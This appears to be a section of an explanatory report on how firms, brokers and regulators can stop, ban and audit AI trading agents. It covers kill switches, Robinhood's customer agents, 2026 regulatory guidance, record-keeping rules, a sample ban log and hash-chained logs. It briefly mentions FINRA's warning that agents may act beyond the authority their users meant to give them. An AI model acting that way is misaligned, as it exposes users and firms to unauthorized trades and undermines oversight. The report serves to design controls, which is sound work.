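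### Should a regulator hold the switch?

At present, a regulator usually sends an order to firms and exchanges, which carry it out. It could instead have its own connection to each firm's gates and stop an agent directly.

Direct access saves time only after the regulator has decided. For a bank whose agents send 200 orders a second, cutting the delay from two and a half minutes to one second would stop up to 29,800 orders. But a faster connection would have changed little in the Lingjun and Jane Street cases, because the Shenzhen exchange banned Lingjun a day after 42 seconds of selling, and SEBI investigated Jane Street for months.

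The regulator would also make mistakes that the firm would not. It might see an agent selling heavily without knowing that the sales hedge options held elsewhere. The firm's staff can check this before they act if they have a few seconds.

Security is a stronger objection. If 300 firms gave a regulator access, a thief with the regulator's credentials could halt trading at all of them at once and profit by betting beforehand that prices would fall. No firm could protect itself against the theft of those credentials, though each can limit the damage if its own are stolen.

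It would also be hard to say who was responsible for the losses. If a regulator's stop left a desk unhedged and cost it £20 million, the firm would blame the regulator, but UK law generally protects the FCA from damages claims unless it acts in bad faith. In the United States, the arrangement would conflict with the market access rule, which gives brokers exclusive control of their checks.

The regulator could get most of the speed without these problems by issuing signed, machine-readable orders. It would send each order to exchanges, which already have kill switches, and to firms, whose gates would check the signature and apply the order. The exchange could enforce a ban even if a firm refused to, and the regulator would not need access to the firm's systems.

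### Agents that belong to customers

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts, according to WSB-TV's *Is agentic trading safe?*. The agent, which may run on a model such as Claude, can trade in a separate account without asking first. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that customers receive a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time.

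Robinhood classes these agents as outside tools that it does not control, supervise or audit. A spokesperson said that "customers are solely responsible" for how agents are built and what they do, according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026). The head of an Australian regulatory reporting company agreed, arguing that people who give an agent permission to trade are as responsible for its trades as if they had made them themselves.

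That is a reasonable way to divide losses between customer and broker, but a contract with the customer cannot remove the broker's duties to its regulators. The agent's orders reach the market through Robinhood, so the market access rule requires Robinhood to check them as it would any others. The broker may also be the only one able to stop the agent in time. Robinhood warns that agents' strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and a customer who is asleep will not see a notification. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects responsibility to fall on whoever is able to prevent the harm.

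In the authority table, the customer would have the same authority as the trader, with one difference. Customers may disconnect and reconnect their own agents without anyone's consent, but they can't lift a block that the broker has imposed. Grant's ruling suggests that a broker with terms like Robinhood's in 2021 could impose such a block without notice. But the court assumed the agreement was valid because the investors never argued that it was unenforceable, so a future customer could still challenge it.

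A disconnect button should also require the user to choose whether to cancel the agent's resting orders. Mondaq notes that canceling existing orders is not necessarily the same as preventing new ones.

Other firms restrict customers' agents before they start trading. Public, another US broker, requires the customer to approve an agent before it goes live, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase relies on strict limits that the customer sets on trade size and spending. Neither method would help much if a widely used model failed. Of ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect agents, nine allow Claude, so a ban on agents using one faulty version might have to apply at nearly all ten firms.

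### What regulators said in 2026

US regulators have mostly told firms to apply existing rules. In January FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned that agents might act beyond the authority their users meant to give them and that their decisions could be hard to trace. FINRA executive Greg Ruppert noted in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that these observations created no new requirements. In its annual report, FINRA asks firms to consider how to track agents' actions, where to involve a person and how to restrict what agents do. FINRA's *GenAI* leaves those decisions to the firms. In October FINRA's chief information officer said that firms' supervisory duties "don't change because of AI" and that firms need people who are accountable for it, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

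The SEC plans to check whether firms' use of AI fits their existing duties and matches what they tell investors, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. Jarvis (2026) reported in *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* that the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands". In June, seven Democratic members of Congress sent the SEC 13 questions, including when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser.

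In July, the UK's FCA published the Mills Review on how AI will change financial services by 2030. According to Adoni, the review discussed agents that steer consumers' financial choices but did not directly mention trading by agents.

Bonabi (2026), in *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance*, argues for relying on existing duties because clients have used automated strategies for decades. He founded a company that sells compliance software, so he gains if firms spend more on supervision. His argument is strongest for an agent that carries out a client's own instructions, and he accepts that the analysis gets harder once an agent recommends or chooses investments. Under existing duties, each broker decides who may stop a customer's agent and how quickly, so two brokers could treat the same agent very differently.

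### What the law requires firms to keep

In the EU and the UK, a firm that uses high-frequency algorithmic trading must record every order it submits, including those it later cancels, and keep the records for five years. RTS 6 prescribes the format, which includes a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, so an investigator can find out which agent sent an order.

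Under SEC Rule 17a-4, US brokers must keep records of orders and of communications about their business for three years, and some core records, such as the daily list of trades, for six. A broker must also keep the written description of its market access controls until three years after it stops using them.

Rule 17a-4 used to require brokers that stored records electronically to keep them in a form that no one could alter or erase. Since 2023, brokers may instead keep records that can be changed, if the system has an audit trail. It must log each change or deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it, and the system must be able to recreate the original record. An audit trail suits a list of bans that changes every day.

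Firms can fail at basic record-keeping. In January 2025 Robinhood agreed to pay $45 million to settle a range of SEC charges, according to SVDaily's *SEC Charges Robinhood With $45 Million in Penalties* (2025). Among other failures, it had not protected copies of its core databases from deletion or modification, or kept some of its messages with customers from 2020 and 2021.

Neither RTS 6 nor Rule 17a-4 expressly requires a firm to record why it imposed a trading ban. The three-year US retention period is also short for records of a ban. For the January 2021 GameStop restriction, it would have ended in January 2024, five months before Branch's ruling. A firm should keep its directives for at least five years, and longer if a dispute is unresolved.

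### A log of one ban

Here is what the log of the ban on the brewer might contain, if the bank had 14 resting orders in the shares:

```
DIRECTIVE 147, version 1

1  10:40:00.0  Lending     Tells compliance officer of
               department  the expected default
2  10:40:50.0  Officer     Signs the ban
                           (reason in sealed file)
3  10:40:50.2  All gates   Apply the ban, lists match
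4  10:40:50.3  Bank        Asks exchange and broker to
                           cancel 14 resting orders
5  10:40:50.6  Exchange    Reports 12 orders cancelled
6  10:40:51.0  Gate A      Rejects agent 12's order
                           to buy 500
7  10:40:52.0  Exchange    Reports 1 order for 500
                           executed at 10:40:50.4
8  10:43:10.0  Broker      Confirms last order cancelled
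```

The gates took a fifth of a second, but the ban was not complete until two minutes and 20 seconds after the officer signed it, because one order was with a slow broker. Line 7 accounts for a purchase made after the ban began. Without that line, an investigator might suspect that someone had made an exception.

A log should also record how much power an approval had. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a certificate for each important action by an AI agent, recording the authority behind it, the system's assumptions at the time, and the outcome. The certificate distinguishes an approval that could have stopped the action from one added afterwards. For a trading agent, this would prevent a firm from presenting a 5 p.m. review as if it had controlled an order sent at 10:40 a.m.

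### Hash-chaining and its limits

A firm that keeps its own log could edit it after a dispute begins. Hash-chaining makes such edits detectable. The system computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is entry number *n*, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and *H* is the function that computes it. As a simplified example, suppose the entries are the numbers 12, 45 and 30. Starting from 1, each step multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. The fingerprints are 19, 78 and 76. If someone later changes 45 to 46, they become 19, 79 and 83, so the last fingerprint shows that an earlier entry was changed. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it infeasible to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

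The chain doesn't protect the record if the firm holds the only copy, because the firm can alter an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints. The firm therefore has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor, at regular intervals. If it sends one every minute, it can secretly rewrite no more than the last minute of entries.

Even then, the chain cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the officer recorded a false reason at 10:40, the chain would preserve it. It also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, such as a telephone call from another firm. The exchange's records can expose missing orders, but unlogged conversations are much harder to find. Tamper-evident records help people examine a decision later but do not improve it when it is made. In Wang's tests on 96 recorded sequences of agent actions, removing the integrity checks made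 the proof unstable but did not change the system's decisions about which actions to allow or review.

If the reasons are confidential, the bank can put a fingerprint of the sealed file in line 2 to prove later that the file has not changed since 10:40:50. The file should include a long random number so that a trader can't test a guess, such as "loan default expected", by computing its fingerprint.

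### Forged, self-serving and forgotten directives

A signature stops someone from forging a directive without the officer's key, but not from stealing the key or tricking her into signing. For example, a caller who imitates the chief executive's voice might persuade her to lift a ban. A false stop usually does less harm than a false restart, so the gates should apply a signed stop at once, and staff can confirm it afterwards by calling the issuer on a known number. For an order to lift a ban, staff should make that call before the gates apply it.

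A genuine ban can also serve the firm's own interests. Suppose a broker has sold short a million shares of a company and then forbids its customers to buy them. If the price falls by $10, the broker gains $10 million. Such a ban might still be justified, so it shouldn't be prohibited outright. But the log should include the firm's position in the security when the ban began, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on that position should review the decision within a day. The stakes for customers can be large. Robinhood customers' GameStop shares fell in value from a peak of $2.6 billion before the restriction to $1.2 billion the next day, though the restriction may not have been the only cause.

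The damage from forgotten restrictions is harder to see. On the morning of the GameStop restriction, Robinhood also switched off automatic approval of new accounts, which the House committee's staff describe as a spontaneous decision. Employees debated when to switch it back on, and by the next morning about 730,000 applications were waiting. When a restriction is about to expire, the reminder should go to a second person as well as the issuer, because the issuer may have changed jobs or be reluctant to admit that the danger has passed.

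Giving compliance officers the power to stop trading can increase their personal liability. In the United States, FINRA's position since 2022 has been that it will charge a chief compliance officer with failing to supervise only if the firm had given that person supervisory duties. Making the officer responsible for stopping agents may count as giving such duties. In the UK, the head of compliance is usually a senior manager, and the FCA can fine senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

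An officer who fears a penalty for missing a bad trade, but none for stopping a good one, will tend to stop too many trades. If her bonus depends on the trading desk's profits, she will tend to stop too few. The firm can reduce both pressures by setting her pay independently of the desk and judging her decisions by what she knew at the time. The log is her best evidence of what she knew, although it will also show any warning she received and did not act on.
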